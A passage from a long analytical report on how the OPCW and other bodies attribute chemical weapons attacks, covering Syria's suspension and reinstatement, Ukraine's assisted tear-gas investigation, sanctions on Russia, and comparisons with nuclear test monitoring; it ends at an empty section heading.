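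Supporters have the stronger case when the suspected user is a member state. Their argument from compliance applies less well when the IIT names Islamic State, which is not a party to the treaty. Supporters can reply that Article VIII also requires the Conference to promote the treaty's purpose, which includes preventing anyone from using chemical weapons. But this reasoning could justify many new tasks, and that makes Russia's worry about the limits of the OPCW's powers more reasonable.

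Russia's vote for resolution 2235 is consistent with its legal position, because the Security Council can create investigative bodies under the UN Charter regardless of what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. But the vote shows that Russia once accepted OPCW involvement in naming culprits, under an arrangement it could later end. The Conference or the Executive Council could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on the dispute if the UN General Assembly authorised the request.

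### Paragraphs 10, 19 and 20

The OPCW's authority outside Syria depends on three paragraphs of the 2018 decision (C-SS-4/DEC.3). In paragraph 10, the Conference instructed the Secretariat to set up arrangements to identify users of chemical weapons in Syria. The IIT works under that instruction.

In paragraph 19, the Conference "underscored" the value of independent investigations by the Secretariat aimed at making "universal attribution" easier. Under paragraph 20, the Secretariat may provide expertise to a member state that asks for help identifying the perpetrators of a possible chemical attack on its territory. That state remains in charge of the investigation.

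Arias told the Conference in November 2025 that paragraph 19 expresses a principle and gives the Secretariat no task. He said the policy-making organs would have to decide case by case whether to use an independent team to identify perpetrators outside Syria. He added that a general power to name culprits in any member state had been "out of the question" in June 2018. Arias knew the negotiations first-hand because he was Spain's ambassador to the OPCW at the time.

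The decision's wording supports him, because the Conference would hardly have needed a separate instruction for Syria if paragraph 19 already authorised the Secretariat to name culprits everywhere. Al-Bab quotes another line of the decision that sounds broader, that those involved in an attack on any member's territory "should be identified", but that line does not specify who should identify them.

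Paragraph 19 could still matter if the Secretariat had another legal basis for an investigation. In a Part XI investigation, for example, inspectors already have to report information about a weapon's origin, and a Director-General could cite paragraph 19 as a reason to pursue that information thoroughly. Using the paragraph to create a second IIT without a vote would be much harder to defend and would give Russia a better legal objection than it has to the first.

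### The British and Ukrainian requests

Ukraine asked the OPCW in July 2025 to establish a formal attribution mechanism, according to The Gaze's *Ukraine Urges OPCW to Establish Attribution Mechanism*. Its ambassador, Andriy Kostin, wanted a body that would confirm the use of banned substances and identify who used them. The request is compatible with Arias's reading, because the policy-making organs could have created such a body.

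Britain argued that no new authority was necessary. The UK government's *OPCW 107th Executive Council UK national statement* records that Britain had previously used Article IX to ask the Executive Council to help clarify reports of Russian breaches in Ukraine. That procedure can produce answers from governments, but it does not by itself authorise investigators to name a culprit. In October 2025 the British ambassador, Rampling, said in *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that member states had urged the Secretariat to attribute the breaches "under already existing mandates". He backed Ukraine's request for help in identifying the perpetrators and told the Secretariat to act swiftly.

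Rampling did not specify which mandates he meant. If he meant paragraph 20, Britain and Arias disagreed mainly about how active the Secretariat should be. If he meant paragraph 19, they disagreed about whether the Secretariat could issue its own attribution. The *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* from the same session did not resolve this, because it called for "effective attribution" through appropriate international mechanisms without saying whether those mechanisms already existed.

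By March 2026, Ukraine, Rampling and Arias were all working with paragraph 20. Ukraine (2026) told the Executive Council that the Secretariat was supporting its national investigation under the Conference's decisions. Rampling welcomed the Secretariat's commitment to help Ukrainian-led attribution and urged the Council to support it. Arias said in a speech published by the OPCW that he was still discussing further steps with Ukraine.

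### How an assisted national investigation worked

Üzümcü suggested in 2024 that Ukraine could use paragraph 20. Ukraine later became the first state to do so, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua (2026). Britain could have asked for the same help after Dawn Sturgess was poisoned in Amesbury, days after the Conference created the procedure, but it requested only technical assistance with the chemical. To use paragraph 20 for Navalny's poisoning in 2020, Germany would have had to argue that the attack took place on German territory.

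The Ukrainian report covers one attack. Investigators concluded that on 20 September 2024 a Mavic 3, a small commercial drone, dropped an RG-Vo grenade containing the tear gas CS on a border guard post near Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region (Meanwhile in Ukraine, *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?*, 2026). In November 2024, the OPCW had confirmed CS in samples from this attack. Ukrainska Pravda (2024) reported that the OPCW stressed at the time that it had not tried to identify the chemical's source.

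Ukrainian investigators took up the questions the laboratories had left open. They traced how the grenades were made and supplied, according to h.ua. They also found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel showing a tear gas grenade falling on Ukrainian troops, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). They concluded that Russian troops had used CS and so broken the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Ukrinform's *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*, a report from Ukraine's state news agency. Ukraine thus combined a finding of use, an attribution and a legal judgement in one document.

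The Secretariat assessed how the Ukrainians had collected samples, examined digital evidence and maintained the chain of custody, and it found their procedures consistent with its own standards. It did not make its own finding that Russian forces were responsible. It circulated the report to all member states on 17 November 2026 at Ukraine's request.

Russia's envoy said that the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). The Secretariat's assessment does not fully answer this objection, because investigators can correctly handle a file that somebody faked earlier. Without the video, Ukraine would still have the samples, a Russian-made grenade and the fact that its own troops held the position. This evidence makes a Russian attack likely, but someone trying to frame Russia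 could have used a captured grenade. The video is therefore more important for attribution than for establishing that CS was present.

Ukraine's delegation described another RG-Vo grenade, recovered near Kizomys in the Kherson region in April 2025, with most of its factory stamp removed. Ukraine says the remaining number, 862, is the code of a Russian institute that makes military pyrotechnics. The code can identify the manufacturer, and the damage to the stamp suggests that someone tried to conceal it, but neither identifies the unit that used the grenade.

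National authorities can go further than the OPCW by accusing individuals. On 19 November Ukrainian prosecutors named Colonel Petr Popov, commander of Russia's 345th Air Assault Regiment, as a suspect. They allege that he planned and ordered attacks in which Russian troops dropped at least seven CS grenades near Illinka and a neighbouring village between September 2024 and January 2025. This notice of suspicion is a formal accusation that prosecutors would still have to prove in court. Ukraine had issued a similar notice to another Russian colonel, Roman Shkroba, in February 2025.

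Arias had predicted that the Secretariat's participation would give a national report more legitimacy and credibility. That prediction is reasonable for critics who suspect careless handling of evidence. The Secretariat's participation does less to reassure those who distrust Ukraine's interpretation, because Ukraine, which is at war with the suspect, still chose the incident, led the inquiry and drew the conclusion. The procedure is also slow for a conflict of this size. The report appeared almost 26 months after the attack, and Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022.

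### What the Council and the Conference did about Ukraine

The best-known decisions of the Executive Council's July 2026 session concerned Syria. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) says that the Council restored by consensus the rights Syria had lost in 2021. The Council also approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared weapons, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Russia used the session to press its own accusations against Ukraine. According to RIA Novosti, Tarabrin said that Ukrainian forces had used munitions containing chloropicrin, a choking agent, in the Donetsk region on 6 January and 17 April, and that Russia was waiting for the Council to react.

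The Conference met in late November, after member states had received the Ukrainian report. On 25 November the EU and 34 governments demanded that Russia stop using tear gas and similar agents as weapons in Ukraine. They wrote that the next steps must include identifying perpetrators "through the mechanisms of the OPCW", according to *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News. Their appeal implies that the Council had not created a team to do this in July. As a joint statement by some of the members, it gave the Secretariat no new authority. Russia's deputy representative, Azar Dzhioev, replied the same day that its accusers had offered no evidence for any of the incidents and had falsified facts, the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026) reported.

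A team for Ukraine would need support from many more states than signed that statement. The different routes also give opponents different ways to stop an investigation.

| Route | Approval needed | What can stop it | Attribution work so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolution | Nine of 15 votes, with no veto | One permanent member | JIM, 2015–2017 |
| OPCW Conference decision | Two-thirds of votes cast for or against | More than one no vote for every two yes votes | IIT, since 2019 |
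| OPCW Executive Council decision | 28 of 41 members | 14 members that oppose, abstain or stay away | No separate team |
| Help under paragraph 20 | A request from the state investigating an attack on its territory, and the Secretariat's agreement | That state's decision not to ask | Ukraine's 2026 report |

Winning a vote in the Conference might be harder than it was in 2018. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, but it received 46 votes, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). If those 46 states voted against an attribution team for Ukraine, supporters would need 92 votes, ten more than they won in 2018. This estimate is rough because governments often trade votes in elections for seats, and some that backed Russia's candidacy might abstain on attribution.

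### When the accused government controls the territory

Paragraph 20 works best when the state seeking attribution also controls the site of the attack. Russia has asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit of its own, and in March 2026 Arias said the two sides were still clarifying legal and technical points. Russia expects the experts to come in 2027, according to the newspaper Izvestia (2026). Much of the fighting is on land that Russia claims but most governments regard as Ukrainian, and an OPCW visit there at Russia's invitation could appear to recognise Russia's claim.

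In Sudan, the accused government would have to request an investigation of its own forces. The United States said in 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024 during its civil war, but Sudan denied this. Rampling welcomed talks between the two governments and encouraged Sudan to investigate the allegations thoroughly. Sudan could ask the Secretariat to help under paragraph 20, but a government that had ordered chemical attacks would have little reason to do so.

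Other members can request a challenge inspection or a Part XI investigation without Sudan's invitation, although the Director-General cannot start either. Inspectors would also need safe access. RUSI concluded that similar inspections on the front line in Ukraine would require both sides to agree to a ceasefire and keep to it. In March 2026 Arias told the Executive Council that the Secretariat had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further work on Sudan, and that the matter remained with the member states.

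## What naming the culprit has done to access, trust and penalties

Governments that want to keep attribution separate from findings of use mainly argue that an accused state is more likely to admit inspectors who cannot name it, and that a technical body that blames nobody can keep the support of all its members. Critics reply that the separation protects the guilty, gives evidence time to disappear and leaves the naming to governments whose intelligence others cannot check. Syria and Russia offer a rough test of these arguments, because international teams named Syria while only other governments have named Russia.

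### Which inspectors Syria admitted

The Assad government accepted the FFM in 2014 on terms that barred it from assigning responsibility, but never let the IIT into the country. It refused the IIT's repeated requests for access to Saraqib. When the team blamed the Syrian air force for the attack there in an April 2021 report, the foreign ministry called its conclusions "unfounded and fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. The IIT cannot compel anyone to provide information. In June 2024 the Secretariat asked Syria for information about Kafr Zeita and offered to meet wherever its officials chose, but the OPCW never received a reply.

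The IIT gained access to Syria only after Assad fled in December 2024. One of its members first entered the country on 8 February 2025, as part of Arias's delegation to Damascus, and the new president promised full access for both the FFM and the IIT. IIT members returned in June and September. However, the new leaders had little reason to hide their predecessor's crimes, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how a government would treat investigators who might name it as responsible.

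Assad's different treatment of the two teams supports the access argument, but he had other reasons to accept the FFM. Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention only months earlier, under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria's voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026). The FFM was also useful to the government, which could ask it to investigate alleged rebel attacks such as the one in Al-Yarmouk.

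Syria had also admitted the JIM, which had the power to name it as a culprit. JIM officials held talks in Damascus, and in October 2017 a JIM team visited Shayrat, the airbase that the United States had linked to the Khan Shaykhun attack. Russia, Syria's main ally, had voted to create the JIM but opposed the IIT from the start. Russia's opposition may therefore explain Syria's refusal to admit the IIT just as well as the team's power to name culprits does.

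The bar on naming culprits may have helped inspectors enter Syria, but they still did not get honest cooperation or reliable information once they were there. In the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Executive Council referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the former government. Much of the OPCW's work in that period was checking Syria's declared stockpile, which did not involve attribution. Days after Assad fell, Arias told the Council that Syria had still not declared its full chemical weapons programme (OPCW, 2024).

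Naming Syria may have made it less cooperative with the OPCW. In April 2021 Iran warned that punishing Syria could damage its cooperation with the OPCW Secretariat. Syria then refused a visa to the lead expert of the team checking its declaration, and the team's formal consultations in Damascus stopped for more than two years. The timing supports Iran's warning. But Syria had been giving the team incomplete answers since 2014, and the consultations had never produced a full declaration.

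The IIT named culprits and published four reports before anyone on the team entered Syria, but being shut out made its findings easier to attack. The *Statement by the Delegation of the Islamic Republic of Iran* to the OPCW (2021) complained that the IIT had relied on open sources and had not maintained a proper chain of custody. Syria, Iran's ally, had helped to create these weaknesses by refusing to admit the team.

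The refusal also weakened Syria's defence. Quinn and Masterson (2021), in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, report that Syria's claim that the Saraqib attack was staged appeared to depend on material Syria would not share with the IIT. The investigators found no concrete evidence for the claim.

### How naming divided the OPCW's members

Russia was willing to condemn chemical attacks in Syria as long as nobody named the attacker. In March 2015, after the FFM found that chlorine had been used as a weapon in several attacks, the Security Council condemned its use in resolution 2209. Fourteen members, including Russia, voted in favour, and Venezuela abstained.

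That agreement ended after the JIM blamed the Syrian government in 2016. When the OPCW's Executive Council condemned Syria that November, 28 members voted in favour, the minimum required. Russia, China, Iran and Sudan voted against, and nine members abstained. The OPCW's own staff did not yet have the task of naming culprits, which belonged to the JIM, a separate body. The dispute still reached the OPCW because its members had to decide how to respond to the JIM's findings.

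The division deepened after the 2018 vote to create the IIT. Members have since resorted to voting on decisions about Syria, according to *Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological disarmament. The 2018 review conference ended without a final report, partly because members could not agree on wording about Syria. The 2023 conference also failed to agree on one. Some states also opposed the OPCW's budget because it moved unspent money to the IIT.

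In April 2021 the Conference of the States Parties voted to suspend some of Syria's rights. The result shows how many states supported the decision and which ones did.

| Regional group | Members | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 11 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Asia | 56 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
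| Western Europe and others | 29 | 28 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 193 | 87 | 15 | 34 | 57 |

Fifteen states voted against suspending Syria, down from the 24 that had opposed the IIT in 2018. No state that had supported the IIT voted against the suspension, so by this measure the OPCW did not lose its supporters by naming Syria. Two former opponents, Botswana and the Philippines, voted in favour, and another eight, including India and South Africa, abstained.

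But support was much broader in Europe than elsewhere. In Africa, Asia and Latin America, only 41 of 141 members voted for the suspension. The Trench warned that states in these regions might stop taking sides if they saw the OPCW's disputes as a conflict between East and West. China similarly complained that the vote had hurt the OPCW's reputation and would aggravate confrontation, according to CCTV+'s *Netherlands-Syria/Chemical Weapons* (2021).

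Members reached consensus on Syria again in July 2026, when the Executive Council restored Syria's rights. Taha (2026), in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, reports that 67 states sponsored the decision. The consensus suggests that much of the division had been about Assad's government and could end with it. The decision was also easier to agree on, because states that had voted to punish Assad wanted to encourage his successors, and states that had opposed the punishment had little reason to prolong it. Members remain divided over Ukraine.

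### The suspension of Syria's rights

The IIT's first report gave the policy-making organs what the FFM could not: a state to hold responsible. On 8 April 2020 the IIT attributed the three Lataminah attacks to the Syrian air force. Three months later the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to take three steps:

- declare the facilities where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used in the attacks
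- declare all the chemical weapons and production facilities it still had
- resolve the outstanding questions about its original declaration.

In October Arias reported that Syria had done none of these things. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Council, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in either body. The OPCW had never before suspended a member's rights.

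In *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the OPCW's Conference condemned the attacks "as reported by the IIT" and adopted the team's findings without holding its own inquiry. It also concluded that if Syria had used chemical weapons in 2017, it could not have declared and destroyed all of them after joining the treaty. This conclusion depends on investigators having identified the user, because sarin made by a rebel group and used at Lataminah would not be evidence about Syria's declaration. The undeclared munitions that inspectors found in 2026 support the Conference's conclusion.

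Iran argued that the suspension was unlawful because the Conference had acted without a proper recommendation from the Council. This objection is weak because the Council had already decided in July 2020 to recommend action if Arias reported that Syria had missed the deadline. Iran's complaint that the suspension was unfair is stronger, since Syria had destroyed all 27 of its declared production facilities, but their destruction does not rebut the evidence of undeclared weapons.

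The suspension was a mild penalty. Syria was still a member, could attend meetings and submit documents, and remained bound by all its obligations. The Reuters report *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Meijer, 2026) describes the suspension as "largely symbolic". Assad's government did not complete the required steps in the more than three years between the suspension and its fall.

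Naming the government did not stop the attacks either. The JIM first publicly blamed it in August 2016, and seven of the ten attacks that the JIM and the IIT have attributed to Syrian government forces took place after that date. These figures cannot show whether attacks became more or less frequent, because investigators chose which attacks to examine. The IIT's effect is harder to judge because it began work in June 2019, more than a year after the last attack it has attributed.

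These facts weaken the claim that separation is to blame for impunity. The OPCW needed attribution to punish Syria at all, but Assad could ignore the penalty it imposed.

### How Syria regained its rights

Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights once the Director-General reported that it had completed all three steps. The new government made considerable progress. In 2025 Syria's envoy to the OPCW, Katoub, said inspectors had visited 23 suspected sites and collected more than 6,000 documents since Assad's fall, according to Ammon News. On 15 June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to add facilities, materials, munitions and storage sites. But 19 of the 26 issues the Secretariat had raised were still unresolved at the end of that month, Abdulghany notes.

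In the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference authorised the Executive Council to restore Syria's rights on the basis of "any progress made", without Syria first having to meet the original condition. It said the decision set no precedent. The Council restored the rights on 9 July 2026 but left Syria's remaining obligations in place.

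This was a reasonable way to treat a government that had inherited the problem and was helping to solve it. Keeping the penalty until inspectors had resolved every outstanding issue would have punished the people who were opening the sites to them. But Syria recovered its rights because its government changed, before it had met the Conference's terms. A future government under suspension could argue for the same leniency, whatever the Conference wrote about precedent.

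The suspension may have given the OPCW some influence over the new Syrian government. Katoub said the government wanted its rights back without waiting for the next annual session. But it also wanted foreign recognition and relief from other sanctions, so it would probably have cooperated anyway.

### The penalties on Russia

Governments punished Russia faster than the OPCW punished Syria. Britain announced the expulsion of 23 Russian diplomats on 14 March 2018, ten days after the Salisbury poisoning. By the end of the month, more than 20 other governments had announced expulsions too, bringing the total to over 150 diplomats. The OPCW did not confirm the identity of the nerve agent until 12 April. Russia expelled a similar number of diplomats in return.

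A government may expel a diplomat without giving a reason, so Britain's allies did not have to prove that Russia was responsible. They relied on British intelligence and their own assessments. Some governments, including Austria's, expelled nobody. Without an international finding of responsibility, each government had to decide how far to trust Britain, which is the problem that critics of separation describe.

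In August 2018 the United States formally determined that Russia had used a chemical weapon. A 1991 American law then required the government to impose sanctions, which first restricted exports of sensitive technology and later American banks' lending to the Russian state. In October 2018 the European Union created its own sanctions system for chemical weapons and used it against people linked to the Salisbury attack and, later, to Navalny's poisoning.

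The measures have continued for years. On 6 July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven people and two scientific institutes, the Signal centre and a military medicine institute, over the agents used against Navalny and in Salisbury, according to ABC News' *UK sanctions Russian labs and people over chemical weapons* (2026). Such sanctions typically freeze assets and ban travel, so they have little effect on a scientist who works for the Russian state and keeps no money abroad.

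The OPCW has never formally found that Russia broke the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its Secretariat confirmed a nerve agent in the Skripal case and in Navalny's 2020 poisoning, but Meduza points out that this did not lead to a decision against Russia. Even Russia's critics were careful in joint statements. At the session that suspended Syria's rights, 58 states condemned the use of a toxic chemical "in the Russian Federation against Alexei Navalny", without saying in that sentence who had carried out the attack.

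Russia has nevertheless lost influence at the OPCW. It lost its seat on the Executive Council in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and failed to regain it in 2024 and 2025. It lost another election in November 2026, this time to Poland and Estonia, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The Ukrainian news site bigmir.net reported that Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, presented the result as a judgement on Russia's conduct, arguing that a state that systematically violates the treaty cannot oversee it.

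An election is a poor substitute for a finding of non-compliance. Governments do not have to explain their votes, and some may have been reacting to the invasion rather than to chemical weapons. Russia also had no chance to answer specific charges, which it would have had in a formal compliance case. But the election did not require governments to agree on the evidence, and Russia could not veto the result.

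Tarabrin, Russia's ambassador, complained after the vote that states with common military and political interests would hold more than a third of the Council's seats, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. A group of that size can block any decision of substance if it votes together, but it needs support from other states to pass one. Tarabrin's figure therefore does not mean that Russia's opponents could impose a finding against it.

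### Why the outcomes for Syria and Russia differ

| | Syria | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Named by | The JIM from 2016 and the IIT from 2020 | Other governments and national investigators |
| Early response by other states | American air strikes in April 2017, before any international finding on Khan Shaykhun | Expulsions in March 2018, before the OPCW confirmed the agent |
| Formal OPCW penalty | Suspension of voting and other rights, 2021–2026 | None |
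| Influence lost at the OPCW | Could not vote or hold office | No Council seat since 2023, but still votes in the Conference |
| Protection in the Security Council | Russia's veto | Its own veto |
| What ended the penalties | A change of government led the OPCW to restore its rights | Many sanctions remain in force |

Syria and Russia also differed in power, so this comparison does not show that international attribution caused Syria's suspension, or that Russia escaped only because it was never named in the same way. Syria was a weak state that had joined the treaty under threat of attack. Russia has nuclear weapons, a permanent seat on the Security Council and important trading partners. In 2018 the OPCW's members would not accept a general power to name culprits, so the IIT's mandate covered Syria alone. Power therefore helped to determine which states an international team could name.

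Support from other states also affected whether a penalty could be imposed. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council but could not stop the OPCW from suspending it by a two-thirds vote, which only 15 states opposed. About three times as many voted for Russia's own candidacy in 2026. Those states would not necessarily excuse a chemical attack, but the difference suggests that Russia would be much harder to suspend than Syria, even if an OPCW team named it as responsible for one.

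The attacks also differed in kind. Syrian forces dropped chemical weapons on towns over several years and left craters, munitions and hundreds of witnesses. The poisonings blamed on Russia were covert attacks on individuals. In the two Navalny cases, Russia also controlled the place where the poisoning allegedly happened.

In both countries, governments made their most forceful responses without waiting for an international team to name those responsible. The United States fired 59 missiles at Shayrat three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, and the JIM attributed that attack six months later. Governments that were already convinced acted on their own intelligence, while international attribution seems to have mattered more to states that were not yet convinced. Argentina, Brazil and five other states that had abstained on creating the IIT in 2018 voted to suspend Syria after reading the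 IIT's findings. By contrast, the expulsions of Russian diplomats came almost entirely from members of NATO and the EU and their close partners.

That is some, but not strong, evidence that an international finding can persuade governments outside the accuser's alliance. It is unclear from the votes why states changed their positions, and several of them had changed governments between 2018 and 2021.

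### Evidence lost and gained through delay

Separating the two tasks causes delays when one team has to finish before the other can start. In the Kafr Zeita case, the IIT had to wait more than five years for the FFM's finding, and by 2021 the FFM thought a visit to the site would add little or nothing.

A single team would have avoided only some of this delay. The IIT waited another two years after the FFM reported in January 2022 to open its investigation, so the order of the two stages was not the only cause. Assad's government could also have excluded a single team that had the power to name it as responsible, and investigators might then have lost the early access that the FFM received.

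Time can also make new evidence available. Since March 2025, OPCW teams in Syria have interviewed former experts from the weapons programme and obtained documents they had been unable to see for more than a decade, according to Abdulghany. Orders, storage records and insider testimony may become available only when a government falls. Meanwhile, traces at the site of an attack deteriorate and witnesses forget. An investigation soon after an attack is therefore better placed to establish what happened, but a later one may be more likely to discover who gave the order.

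### How the findings reach criminal courts

The IIT passes its evidence to the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism, which can share it with prosecutors. When the Conference suspended Syria's rights, it also called for the individuals responsible for the attacks, including those who ordered them, to be brought to justice. In March 2026 the French-launched partnership against impunity said that proceedings over chemical weapons were under way in several of its member states (French Foreign Ministry, *International Partnership against impunity for the use of chemical weapons*, 2026).

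The most prominent case concerns the 2013 Ghouta attack, which neither the JIM nor the IIT attributed. Both could examine only incidents on which the FFM had made a finding, and the FFM did not exist in 2013. *France charges Syria ex-general over chemical weapons use* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 French authorities charged Bassam al-Hassan, a former Syrian general, with complicity in crimes against humanity and war crimes. He had headed the security and military office at Assad's presidential palace.

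The French investigation began in 2021 with a criminal complaint from a French-Syrian woman and a campaign group, the Syrian Center for Media and Freedom of Expression. Lebanese officers arrested al-Hassan north of Beirut in November 2026 on a French warrant, according to ABC News' *Former Assad aide held in France over chemical attack* (2026). The UN team's finding that sarin rockets struck Ghouta can help establish the crime, but prosecutors must prove al-Hassan's part in it with other evidence, such as testimony or documents about the chain of command.

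The case shows that prosecutors can bring criminal charges without an international team naming the state first. It also weakens the argument that separation necessarily leads to impunity. However, it took more than 13 years to charge al-Hassan, and he became easier to reach only after his government fell. An IIT finding could still save prosecutors work by identifying a unit, a base and possible witnesses.

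Criminal courts face obstacles that the OPCW does not, since it could suspend Syria's rights without arresting anyone. In July 2025 France's highest court cancelled an arrest warrant for Assad over the same attacks because he had been a serving head of state when judges issued it. Judges issued a new warrant because he was no longer in office, but he lives in Russia, which also shelters the men Britain has charged over Salisbury.

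Future trials in Syria may depend on how inspectors and officials handle the weapons Assad left behind. In November 2026 Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor as OPCW Director-General, said that OPCW teams had verified the destruction of undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Destroying such weapons quickly makes Syria safer but can also remove evidence. Abdulghany argues that officials must first document each site, take samples and preserve them under a secure chain of custody, so that prosecutors can still use the evidence.

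## How nuclear test monitoring, air accident inquiries and courts divide the task

At the OPCW, one team, the FFM, determines whether chemical weapons were used, and another, the IIT, identifies who used them. Other international arrangements divide the work differently. Under the treaty banning nuclear tests, a monitoring network supplies data and states decide what the data mean. Air safety investigators explain a crash and leave blame to the courts. In a 1949 case about naval mines, the International Court of Justice held a state responsible without determining who had laid them.

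| | Who establishes what happened | Who decides on responsibility | What the arrangement depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | States, using shared data and, if they approve one, an inspection | The treaty's governing bodies, or states for themselves | A location that only one state controls |
| Air accidents | Safety investigators who may not assign blame | Prosecutors, courts and other bodies with their own procedures | A separate inquiry with its own evidence |
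| Mines in the Corfu Channel | The International Court of Justice | The same court | Proof that the host state knew, and its consent to the case |

### The roles in the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, oversees a worldwide network that detects vibrations in the ground, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive particles and gases. In February 2026, 307 of the planned 337 facilities were operating, according to the CTBTO (2026).

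A data centre in Vienna locates each event, estimates the uncertainty and screens out events that look natural or non-nuclear, but it does not declare that a state has tested a bomb. The protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBTO, 2023) leaves the final judgement about the nature of any event to the member states, which have access to all the data. A government can ask the centre's experts to help identify the source of an event. The resulting analysis counts as that government's own, much as Ukraine's report on tear gas remained Ukrainian after the OPCW had helped with it.

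Because all members receive the same data, a government can check a neighbour's accusation without relying on the neighbour's intelligence. Britain's allies could not do that after Salisbury. But many governments have too few seismologists of their own to make much use of the data.

Any member can also request an on-site inspection. The 51-member Executive Council must decide within 96 hours, and approval requires at least 30 votes. The accuser and the accused may join the discussion but not vote. Inspectors must then clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place and, as far as possible, gather "any facts which might assist in identifying any possible violator". One team therefore collects evidence about the event and about who was responsible in the same visit, which would avoid the wait between the FFM's work and the IIT's at Kafr Zeita. The inspectors report facts, and the Council considers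 whether anyone has broken the treaty.

No inspection can take place until the treaty enters into force, which requires all 44 listed states to ratify it. Nine ratifications are still missing, including those of China, Russia and the United States. The monitoring network is already operating.

### Why the location usually identifies the tester

To test a bomb underground, a state has to dig a shaft or tunnel, lay cables for instruments and guard the site, often for months. An outsider could hardly do this without the host government noticing, so once seismologists have located a nuclear explosion, they have usually identified the tester too.

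They locate it from the arrival times of seismic waves. Compression waves travel faster than shear waves, so the gap between them grows with distance. For a station fairly close to the event, the distance is roughly

d = Δt × (v₁ × v₂) / (v₁ − v₂)

where Δt is the gap in seconds, v₁ is the speed of the compression waves and v₂ is the speed of the shear waves. In the earth's crust these speeds are about 6 and 3.5 kilometres per second, so each second of delay adds about 8.4 kilometres. Distances from several stations narrow the source down to a small area. The CTBTO's network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, and nobody seriously suggested that another country had carried them out.

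The location of a test also matters legally. The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) obliges each member to "prohibit and prevent" nuclear explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. If a foreign team tested a bomb on a member's territory, that member would have to explain why it had not stopped them. It could argue that it had taken every reasonable step, because the International Court of Justice ruled in 2007 that the duty to prevent genocide requires states to take such steps. But few governments could plausibly say that they had not noticed a nuclear test site on their territory.

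This reasoning is much weaker for chemical weapons. An attacker can carry a chlorine cylinder or a perfume bottle into territory someone else controls, so the place of an attack often identifies the victim's side rather than the attacker's.

### The 1979 flash over the South Atlantic

Early on 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of the kind it was built to detect. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces this pattern because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. The satellite's light sensors did not form an image, and they narrowed the source only to an area about 4,800 kilometres across that included parts of the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and southern Africa.

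American experts disagreed about whether the flash was a nuclear explosion. A White House panel of scientists concluded in 1980 that it probably was not. The difference between the brightness readings from the satellite's two sensors did not fit earlier tests, and the panel suggested that sunlight had reflected off debris after a tiny meteoroid hit the satellite. Scientists at the US Naval Research Laboratory thought a test more likely, partly because of underwater sounds. In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued that those sounds and traces of radioactive iodine in Australian sheep supported the case for a nuclear explosion.

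Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa. Both had joined the 1963 treaty that bans tests in the atmosphere, but the treaty has no inspectors. President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb at sea. South Africa later said it had not yet completed a usable bomb in September 1979, which makes a purely South African test less likely. Neither country has admitted to a test.

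The CTBTO's underwater microphones could probably locate a similar explosion far more precisely today. Even with an exact location in the open ocean, investigators would need shipping records, satellite images or intelligence to identify the ship that had been there. Treaty members can request inspections in areas that no state controls, but an inspection may cover no more than 1,000 square kilometres, and the area in which the 1979 flash could have occurred measured about 18 million. Inspectors might also collect radioactive debris, but to match it to a country they would need to know a good deal about that country's bombs. At Lataminah, the IIT could compare the sarin with chemicals that Syria had surrendered, whereas nuclear powers have handed over no comparable samples of their weapons.

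### The American accusation against China

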